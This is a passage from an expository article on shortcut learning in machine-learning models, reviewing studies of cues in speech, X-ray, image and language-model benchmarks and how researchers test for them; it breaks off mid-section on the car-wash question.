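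The researchers used a *partial-input test*, which removes the part of the input needed for a legitimate answer and checks whether the score stays above chance. They used a speech detector to find the parts of each recording without speech, then joined those parts together. They trained the same kind of classifier on the full recordings, on the non-speech parts, and on the first second alone, and tested it each time on speakers who weren't in the training data. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms; a perfect score is 1. They are for classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0, a speech network, to turn the audio into numbers.

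| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier was predicting the recording site. Its score shows that background sound can reveal the site, which would be a cue in any collection where patients and healthy people were recorded in different places. On MDVR-KCL, classifying from silence was no more accurate than guessing.

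The evidence that silence contains a cue to depression is weak. Only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a program that ignored the audio and called everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Programs given silence scored 0.74 with wav2vec, but only 0.66 and 0.67 with the two other sets of audio features that Jouaiti and Ma tried.

The TORGO result looks the most alarming, but the dataset has only 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them means testing on three. A classifier that labelled each speaker at random would get all three right one time in eight. However, Jouaiti and Ma cite work by Schu and colleagues in which dysarthria classifiers often learned the recording conditions in TORGO, which supports the suspicion of a shortcut. Another possibility is that the classifier used legitimate evidence, because dysarthria can affect breathing and a stretch without speech may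 still contain breaths. A partial-input test works only if the researchers have removed all such evidence.

Jouaiti and Ma then tried to identify the cue in TORGO. They calculated how much each audio feature contributed to the predictions, and loudness contributed the most. This made sense, because loudness depends on factors such as the distance to the microphone. They then equalised the loudness of the recordings, which should have lowered the score if loudness was the cue. The classifier still scored 0.92 on silence, so it didn't need loudness as a cue.

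According to the paper, the study doesn't show that all of the performance comes from such cues, and it doesn't identify the cues precisely. Even a perfect score on silence would show only that a cue is available. To find out whether a classifier trained on full recordings uses that cue, researchers would have to change the background and keep the speech the same.

### Chest X-rays

Models that read chest X-rays have had similar problems. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied COVID-19 detection models that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data but worse on X-rays from elsewhere. According to *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), which summarises an early version of the work, the researchers used explanation methods and image-generating networks and found that high-scoring systems often relied on shortcuts.

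A lower score at another hospital doesn't by itself prove that a model uses the wrong evidence. The other hospital may have different equipment or patients who are harder to diagnose, and either could lower the score of a model that uses the right evidence. More specific tests help. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) looked at models that detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can use the drain to find patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. The models did worse when the researchers excluded images with drains. In another study, cited by Jouaiti and Ma, Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in the X-rays, and some COVID-19 models did no worse.

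In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues traced this kind of problem to an earlier stage of training. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), details an experiment that imitated the early pandemic, when COVID-19 images were scarce. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on the website GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease.

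The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly, but those were all negative, so it could have done that by recognising the source. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative GitHub images. That percentage is rough because there were only 25 such images, but a doctor would need the classifier to distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it within a single source.

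### Cues inherited from another model

Kauffmann and colleagues built this classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers summarising the image. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions from the internet to give each picture and its caption similar numbers. Nobody had to label the pictures by hand, so researchers call this *unsupervised learning*, although the captions provide some human guidance.

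Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP with a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text-like marks on both images. CLIP's training made such marks important, probably because writing in a picture often helps match it with a caption. The COVID-19 classifier used PubMedCLIP's numerical output as its input, and that output emphasised the marks.

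The researchers tested the effect more directly with pictures of trucks. CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP correctly classified 85.0% of a set of truck pictures. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, so that the logo no longer helped distinguish the classes, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Accuracy hardly changed for classifiers built on two other unsupervised networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, or for an ordinary network trained with labels. If the logo had simply damaged the pictures, their accuracy should have fallen too.

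By contrast, in pictures of fish, SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to the people and very little to the fish. They were trained to produce similar numbers for two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough to match the crops. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

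The horse tag came from an accident in the data, but here the training method determined which features the network kept, so collecting more pictures of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues had made the same point in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) about programs that look for unusual images, such as photographs of faulty products.

The later preprint gives the example of a simple fault detector that compared each photograph with pictures of good products, pixel by pixel. It had an F1 score of 0.92, but its decisions drew partly on fine-grained noise. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed out the noise, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the proportion of faults it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

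### What removing a cue achieves

Once researchers know about a cue, they can clean the data and retrain the model, or change the trained model directly. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, proposed using explanation methods to debug models this way. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. The truck classifier then got 85.2% of the original pictures right and 85.0% of those with the logo added. They also blurred the fault detector's input pictures, which raised its F1 score with the changed shrinking method from 0.80 to 0.93.

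The truck result is good evidence that the classifier no longer depends on that logo, because its score is now almost the same with and without the logo. Since the fix changed CLIP itself, other classifiers built on the changed version should benefit too. But the result doesn't show that the classifier now recognises trucks by the right features. It may be relying on another cue, just as the TORGO results must have depended on something other than loudness. Similarly, a Fisher vector model retrained on the horse pictures without their source tags could still use the hurdles.

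Removing a cue can also remove useful evidence. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a way to separate a network's internal activity into components and subtract the one that carries a cue. One component corresponded to Chinese characters in the pictures and was good at picking out the images where the network relied on them. But such components also contained some legitimate evidence, especially evidence against a label.

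Fixing a model that others have built on is slower. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that a flaw may persist after people know about it, because retraining the model is expensive and new versions come out only at intervals. Until a new version fixes the flaw, everyone who has built a classifier on the old one has to deal with the cue separately.

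## What is a shortcut, and why do neural networks learn them?

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging test conditions, such as those of the real world. The models that relied on a source tag, blue padding or a truck logo had all learned shortcuts.

Their example of stars and moons shows where shortcuts fit among the other rules that a network could learn.

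| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Stars and moons moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "star" whenever a pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Look the picture up among memorised ones | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Memorising is an extreme case of *overfitting*, where a rule fits the training data but not new data from the same source. Going by position is a shortcut, while going by shape is the *intended solution*, the rule the task's designers meant the network to learn. Both rules give the right label for every training picture, so nothing in the pictures indicates which one the designers intended.

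### Cows and camels

Suppose a network has to label photographs as "cow" or "camel", with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the photographs, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. The network could use either the background or the animal's shape, but some animals are half hidden or facing away, so it would identify the shape correctly only 90% of the time.

| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
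|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds reversed | 5% | 90% |

If the background and the shape go wrong independently of each other, the network gets its best score on the data its designers supplied by ignoring the shape altogether. The background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of the photographs, while the shape is right and the background wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When the two disagree, the background is therefore about twice as likely to be right. The network could do slightly better if it could tell which shapes it had read reliably.

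Whether it is also the best rule in use depends on how often the background misleads there. If a fraction q of the photographs have random backgrounds, the background rule scores

0.95(1 − q) + 0.50q

This falls below 90% once q is more than one in nine. The designers can't find out what q will be by testing on photographs from the original source. Collecting more of the same photographs doesn't help either, because cows spend most of their time on grass. The designers would have to change the data, for example by pasting the animals onto random backgrounds so that only the shape predicts the label.

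Real networks have learned this kind of rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that could label a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it "a herd of grazing sheep". People also use context to recognise objects faster, but they do much better than networks when it is missing.

### The pull of easy features

In the cow example, the network relies on the background because the background predicts the label better. Networks also learn less predictive features if those features are easier to learn.

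What counts as easy depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to have learned to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. A person would have found colour much easier than smell. Similarly, the network that sorted stars from moons by position had separate connections for each pixel. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over the picture, couldn't have used that shortcut.

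*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple models. Researchers had mostly welcomed it as a reason networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, looked at what happens when the simplest feature isn't the best one. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts in its range of values needed to separate the two classes. One cut is enough if one class has low values and the other has high values, but six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands.

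Shah and colleagues trained neural networks of six sizes on examples that were each a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers was enough to predict the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers could predict the label every time, but only if the network learned to divide its values into seven bands. All the networks scored about 94% or 95% on new examples. When the researchers randomised the number that needed only one threshold, accuracy fell to about 50%, because the networks had learned to use that number and ignore the 49 more accurate ones.

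The networks were able to learn the bands. When the researchers removed the simple number from the data, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, so its presence had lowered their accuracy by five points. With the simple number included, the networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, which is more than that number alone could give. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

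Networks probably learn shortcuts partly because of how training measures error. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common measure encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If an easy feature already gets nearly every example right, little error remains to drive further changes. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, which sometimes fail to learn a second signal for food if they have already learned an equally good one.

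Shah and colleagues found the same bias with images. They joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and swapping the vehicles did not change their answers. One of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to use.

These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this research relies on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature; nobody knows, for example, how many cuts it takes to recognise the shape of a cow.

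### Predictive and available

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the cow example, grass has a predictivity of 95%, but how much a network uses it also depends on its availability.

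To study the two separately, Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that gave it less often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. The two features were correlated, so even a statistically ideal classifier would give the shortcut some weight. They therefore measured

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the ideal classifier's reliance on it

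When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. One network had a bias toward the shortcut of 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a series where the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had little bias.

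Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a very wide network with one layer of nonlinear units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For a predictivity of 90%, μ is about 1.28, and for 85% it is about 1.04. Since 1.28 / 1.04 is about 1.24, the weaker feature gets the upper hand once it is about a quarter more available. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. The derivation rests on several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

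This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually fill most of a picture, are such common shortcuts. When the researchers drew the two features as a circle and a square and gave the shortcut the larger area, a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied on the shortcut too much even when it was less predictive than the other feature. They then used photographs of birds in which the bird was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, the network lost much more accuracy than an ideal classifier would have on photographs where the background contradicted the bird. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, improved the network's accuracy.

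These experiments show a general tendency, which isn't evidence that a particular network has used a particular cue.

### Do size and earlier training help?

If availability matters, a network's earlier training should matter too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test with photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was correlated with its species. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, while one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied more on species. But ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the intended feature was already available to the second network. It might not have had this advantage with an unfamiliar category.

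Earlier training can also make the wrong feature available, as when CLIP's training on captions made writing in a picture important. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds still had too much influence on networks trained on ImageNet. The content of the earlier data seems to matter a great deal. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) concludes that classifiers resist shortcuts better when the layers beneath them learned from clean data. It also finds that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut, which makes repairs harder. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier findings that more accurate image models rely less on backgrounds, and that training data affects the use of spurious features more than the training method does.

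Larger models still learn accidental correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion adjustable numbers, all trained on the same examples of good answers. In these examples, the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to go with answers that had no friendly opening line, and questions in Malay or Indonesian tended to go with short answers. Steering tests with these triggers showed that all three models had clearly learned the correlations. The smallest model had learned them most consistently, but there was otherwise no obvious pattern. Leaving out a friendly opening is harmless, but a model could learn something worse from an accident in the data in the same way.

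*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that score other models' answers about pictures. A reward model should consider the picture and the text together, but it can often do well with only one of them. The largest of the three models tested, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, was the most accurate overall, but all three did badly on the hardest new data. A training method designed to reduce the shortcut raised average accuracy on new data by 6.4 points for the smallest model, 6.8 for the middle one and 10.4 for the largest, which suggests that greater size alone had not solved the problem.

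Giving a model more time to reason has mixed effects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As some of the models reasoned longer, they relied less on hours of study, a good predictor, and more on sleep and stress, which were poor predictors. Claude Opus 4 got worse with more reasoning when it had no examples to learn from, while Qwen3-32B got better.

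### Features that people cannot see

People can see grass and decide that a network shouldn't use it to recognise cows, but they can't see some of the other features that networks use. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. In a famous case, a network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see.

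Many researchers assumed that such errors came from noise that the network had picked up in training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. For a task with two labels, they write the label y as +1 or −1, and define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

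average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robust* if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker may make to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that an attacker can reverse with small changes is *non-robust*.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features predict anything. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They changed the picture very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole collection, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Networks trained normally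 scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

Traces of visible features might have leaked into the new labels, and a commentator, Gabriel Goh, found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. To address this, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment. Instead of picking labels at random, they changed each category's label to that of a particular other category, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would then call an ordinary dog a cat, and score worse than chance. The new networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet, so they must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also worked on ordinary ones.

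Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can also be constructed without using predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into two kinds. Some are small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with meaningful ones, and others are accidental patterns in the data set.

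An invisible feature that predicts the label could be a real property of cats, or it could be an artifact like the source tag on the horse photographs. Ilyas and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two, because it used pictures from the same source as the originals, and a network that relied on the source tag would also have done well on such a test.

### Artifacts and real discoveries

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that people have been too quick to sort such features into signal and noise. He adds a third category, *artifacts*, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the method of observation. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, but it isn't part of the scene. Buckner also used to get visual migraines when he cycled through a certain forest in Germany, probably because of sunlight flickering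 through the trees. He had them nowhere else during his time there, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Equally, a feature isn't an artifact just because people can't see it. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, and plumage that looks dull to a person may look striking to another bird. A network with a high score could be detecting a real feature, like the bird, or an artifact, like Buckner with a migraine.

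Buckner suggests classifying these features, tracing which design choices produce them, and checking whether different methods find the same feature in the same data. The last check should expose artifacts of a particular method, but not a cue in the data, since every method could find it. He also suggests intervening. Treating the migraine changes nothing about the forest, which shows that the aura isn't one of the forest's properties. If changing a pattern in a protein made it fold as a network predicted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner accepts that this may be too strict for some sciences, where researchers can't intervene on what they study.

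Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries that a network might succeed by using real features that hold up well on new data but for which people have no concept. Scientists would then have accurate predictions that they couldn't understand, from a system that couldn't explain them. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem".

Boge's evidence comes from physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to find a new particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from simpler measurements, could no longer be used to identify it. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In the other, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. These were removal tests, but they showed that the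 network depended on valid physics, which it had apparently learned on its own.

Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the position of a pendulum. The network had to compress data on the pendulum's past motion into three numbers. One tracked the damping and another the spring constant, both of which physicists use, and the third hardly varied. The researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to compare them with. If SciNet had found an equally good quantity that physicists don't yet use, they would have seen a number changing for no obvious reason.

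A Clever Hans and an actually smart Hans can look the same at first, because both get high scores from something that nobody intended or recognises. But researchers can test whether a feature still works on data from other instruments, places and times without understanding the feature itself. Similarly, Pfungst could show that Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer before anyone had explained every signal. Choosing which conditions to change is difficult. Boge notes that physicists often train networks on simulations that assume a certain particle mass, and such a network may miss a real particle with a different mass. Testing it on more simulations with the same assumption wouldn't reveal this.

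### When is a feature a cue?

Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations about it. The same feature can therefore be a shortcut in one task and legitimate evidence in another. Buckner makes a similar point about artifacts. A lens flare is usually a flaw, but the director J. J. Abrams put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film as an intended part of the image.

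A network that tells cows from camels by the background can correctly sort one photographer's holiday pictures if the cows appear only on grass and the camels only on sand. If the same network has to warn drivers about cows, the rule will fail when a cow is on the road. The designers decide what the task is and where the rule has to work, but whether it works there is a matter of fact. When the backgrounds are random, the rule scores no higher than 50%.

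A rule can also keep predicting the labels and still be wrong for the task. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer their sex from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Sex was useful for predicting whom the company's managers would have hired, but the tool was meant to find strong candidates. Past decisions were a poor record of who those were, so more data of the same kind would only have confirmed the tool's rule.

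Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who only needs correct answers can accept any feature that stays reliable wherever they use the system, but someone testing for a particular ability needs to know that the system is using that ability. If every colour of paint always had its own smell, the rats could find their way through any painted maze by smell. That would be good enough for a person who just wanted them to reach the food, but smell would still be a shortcut in a test of colour vision.

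## How are cues ruled out in tests of language models?

A researcher who suspects that an image classifier identifies horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph can remove the tag without altering the horse. Cues are harder to remove from a written question, because the word that gives away the answer is often part of the question, and deleting it may change the right answer. Researchers therefore withhold a whole part of the question, rewrite the question so that the cue no longer points to the right answer, or add a cue of their own and test whether the model follows it.

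| Control | What the tester does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Withholds something an honest answer needs | Whether the model uses the cue when it has the whole question |
| Balanced items | Makes a cue equally common in right and wrong answers | Cues that combine several parts of the question |
| Paired items | Changes one fact so that the right answer changes | Shortcuts that happen to work on both versions |
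| Planted hint | Adds, removes or falsifies a tip about the answer | Whether following the tip was reasonable |

### Questions with a part missing

In a task called *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "Nobody is on the stage", the right answer is "contradicts". Someone who sees only the second sentence can't know that, since the first might have described an empty theatre. If the three answers are equally common, that person should be right a third of the time.

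In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair, and the classifiers still did much better than chance. Paid workers had written the second sentences to go with the first ones. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to deny something in it, so the workers unintentionally made words like "nobody" a sign of contradiction, much as von Osten had unintentionally given Hans cues.

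As with the silent recordings, this showed that a cue was available, not that a model given both sentences would use it.

One remedy is to throw out questions that don't need the whole input. Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHIMERA* when building a test of whether models that take both pictures and text understand diagrams. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, used Google's Gemini to write questions about them, and discarded questions that didn't need the image. They then ran a partial-input test on 15 openly available models, using questions about which things a diagram shows, where general knowledge should help least. Some models did about as well without the diagram as with it.

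The filter had evidently let through some questions that didn't need their diagrams. Four people checked a sample of the diagrams. One judged that every question needed its diagram, while another put the share at only 79%.

Chi and colleagues call the effect a "Clever-Hans shortcut" and conclude that the models' apparent strength comes largely from shortcuts, but their averages suggest a more moderate conclusion. On the same kind of question, the 15 models averaged 80.6% with the diagram and 89.5% when they got its content as sentences. A model that answered purely from the wording of the questions wouldn't have gained about nine points from a clearer account of the diagram. So on average the models were using some of the content, even if a few weren't.

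It's also unclear how the successful models answered without the diagram. Chi and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had probably seen much of it in training. A model might have used cues in the wording of the answer options, or it might have remembered the article. Rewriting the options would fix only the first problem.

### The dispute over Centaur

Critics have run partial-input tests on Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. Its developers took Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record describes in plain English what a participant was told, what they saw on each trial and which option they chose. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' theories designed for those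 experiments, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) objected that much of Centaur's success in predicting people's choices might not depend on the tasks. When they gave Centaur only a participant's earlier choices, it still predicted the next one well in some experiments.

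Liu and Ding (2025) tested the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The instructions explain that pressing I accepts a tree, pressing J rejects it, and the aim is to learn which type grows best in each garden. The record then lists the trials. In one trial, the participant gets a tree with level 4 leafiness and level 1 branchiness, presses J, earns nothing, and learns that accepting the tree would have earned 50 points.

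Liu and Ding removed the instructions in one condition. In another, they replaced them with a misleading instruction to always answer J. In the third, they removed everything except the keys the participant pressed. Centaur's predictions got significantly worse in all three conditions. But with missing or misleading instructions, it still beat the psychologists' theories on all four tasks, and with only the keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

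The first condition is weak support for that conclusion, because anyone who read a few dozen trials of the tree task could work out what the keys do and what earns points. Liu and Ding recognised this and used the misleading instruction to get round it, but the trials were still there to learn from. The misleading instruction is also a problem because a good predictor should have ignored it. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant pressed. None of the participants had been told always to press J, and the record showed what they had done.

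The condition with only the keys is more informative because it removes all information about trees and points. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in ways that help predict the next one. On two tasks, these patterns were enough to predict choices better than the psychologists' theories did, so outperforming the theories on those tasks is not evidence that Centaur understood them. This doesn't show whether Centaur relies on the patterns when it has the full record.

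Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, investigated that question in smaller models of the same kind. They trained these models on the same data as Centaur, which they did not test directly, and the models predicted new participants' choices about as well as a reproduction of Centaur did. They then gave eight of the models four versions of the records from 27 experiments. The first version was complete, the second lacked the instructions, the third kept the form of every trial but replaced the details with phrases like "a shape" or "some points", and the fourth kept only the choices. The third and fourth versions also had a minimal statement of which responses were available.

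They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change. If a model gives probability p to the option a participant actually chose, its loss on that choice is −ln p, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options has a loss of ln k. The share of information retained is

R = (ln k − loss on the changed record) / (ln k − loss on the full record)

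With two options, ln k is about 0.693, the loss from uniform guessing. If a model's average loss is 0.500 on the full record and 0.530 without instructions, it retains (0.693 − 0.530) / (0.693 − 0.500), or 84%, of its improvement over guessing. Oh and Gobet also found an average of 84% without instructions.

| Version of the record | Average share retained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
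| Details masked | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet conclude that most of the models' accuracy depends on what the participants saw and what happened after they chose, and that neither the choices nor the form of the trials is enough to explain it.

The negative figures mean that the models did worse than if they had given every option the same probability. A model that had only lost information could still have given the options equal probabilities, so masking probably also caused errors because the models had not been trained on similar records. Pfungst had to rule out the same problem with the blinders. A comparable check here would be to train a new model on masked records. If it also did badly, the masked records would lack the information. Otherwise, the original model's poor results would show only that it handled unfamiliar records badly.

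Another of Oh and Gobet's tests avoids part of this problem because it changes the order of the trials but not their content. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. Each set was chosen independently, so the order of earlier trials should not affect the next choice. In another, people chose between rewards now and later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling the trials barely changed the models' predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second. A model that relied on runs of repeated or alternating choices should have been sensitive to order in both. This evidence is only suggestive because there was just one experiment of each kind.

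Neither side's results suggest that models like Centaur need the instructions much. There is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that they ignore the task and just continue a pattern of key presses. That may be true for a few experiments, including the two in which Xie and Zhu found earlier choices were enough, but it isn't true on average for the smaller models.

None of this shows that Centaur thinks like a person. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that other language models, given information about a standard decision task but no special training on it, could fit people's behaviour about as well as Centaur. Their objection would still hold if Centaur used every detail of every trial, because a system can predict choices accurately without making them the way people do. Oh and Gobet also deny that their models are theories of cognition.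 They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists know how much their own theories leave unexplained.

### Making the cue useless

Instead of withholding part of a question, researchers can rewrite the questions so that a cue no longer predicts the answer. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this for a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks the assumption that connects them. BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, had done well on it. Here is an item of the same kind:

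- Claim: The town should close the swimming pool.
- Reason: The pool loses money.
- Assumption A: The losses are not going to stop.
- Assumption B: The losses are going to stop.

Assumption A is right, and it contains the word "not". In the original test, "not" appeared more often in right assumptions than in wrong ones. Suppose it appears in exactly one of the two assumptions in 60% of items, and that assumption is right 70% of the time. A model that picks the assumption with "not" wherever it can, and guesses otherwise, will score

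0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 62%

Niven and Kao added a second version of each item, in which the claim was negated and the other assumption was right. For example, if the claim is that the town should *not* close the pool, although it loses money, the right assumption is that the losses are going to stop. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so the rule above, which relies on "not", scores 50%. BERT's success disappeared on the balanced test.

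Unlike a search for suspicious words, balancing removes every cue that lies in the assumptions alone, including cues nobody has noticed. Pfungst's card tests did the same for signals from people. But balancing can leave a cue that combines the claim with the assumption. In both versions of the pool item, the claim and the correct assumption together contain exactly one "not". A model could therefore learn to pick the correct assumption by counting the "not"s, without any knowledge of pools or money.

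In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on natural language inference might label a second sentence as following from the first whenever it reuses the first one's words. Their test set, HANS, contains items on which that rule fails. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" uses the same words as "The judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. HANS also contains items where the second sentence does follow, so a model that always answers "follows" gets half of all the items right. Models including BERT mostly answered as the rule predicted.

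A test like HANS is good at catching the shortcut its designers had in mind, but a model that passes may rely on a different one. A developer could also train a model on sentences built from the same templates until it learned the test's patterns. Tests of whether a model can keep track of other people's beliefs use similar alterations, and a model that fails them may still have some of the ability.

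### How a test for one shortcut can reward another

Models much newer than BERT still give answers that depend on a misleading cue. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, but in this case you need to take the car with you to wash it.

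An obvious test for this mistake is to write many questions with a hidden requirement and count how often a model gets them right. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could do well by always choosing the more cautious option. "Drive" is the right answer for someone who wants to wash a car, but not for someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. If every question is about washing the car, the test can't distinguish a model that takes into account that the car has to be there from one that always answers "drive".

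Li and colleagues first looked at how distance affected the answers of seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

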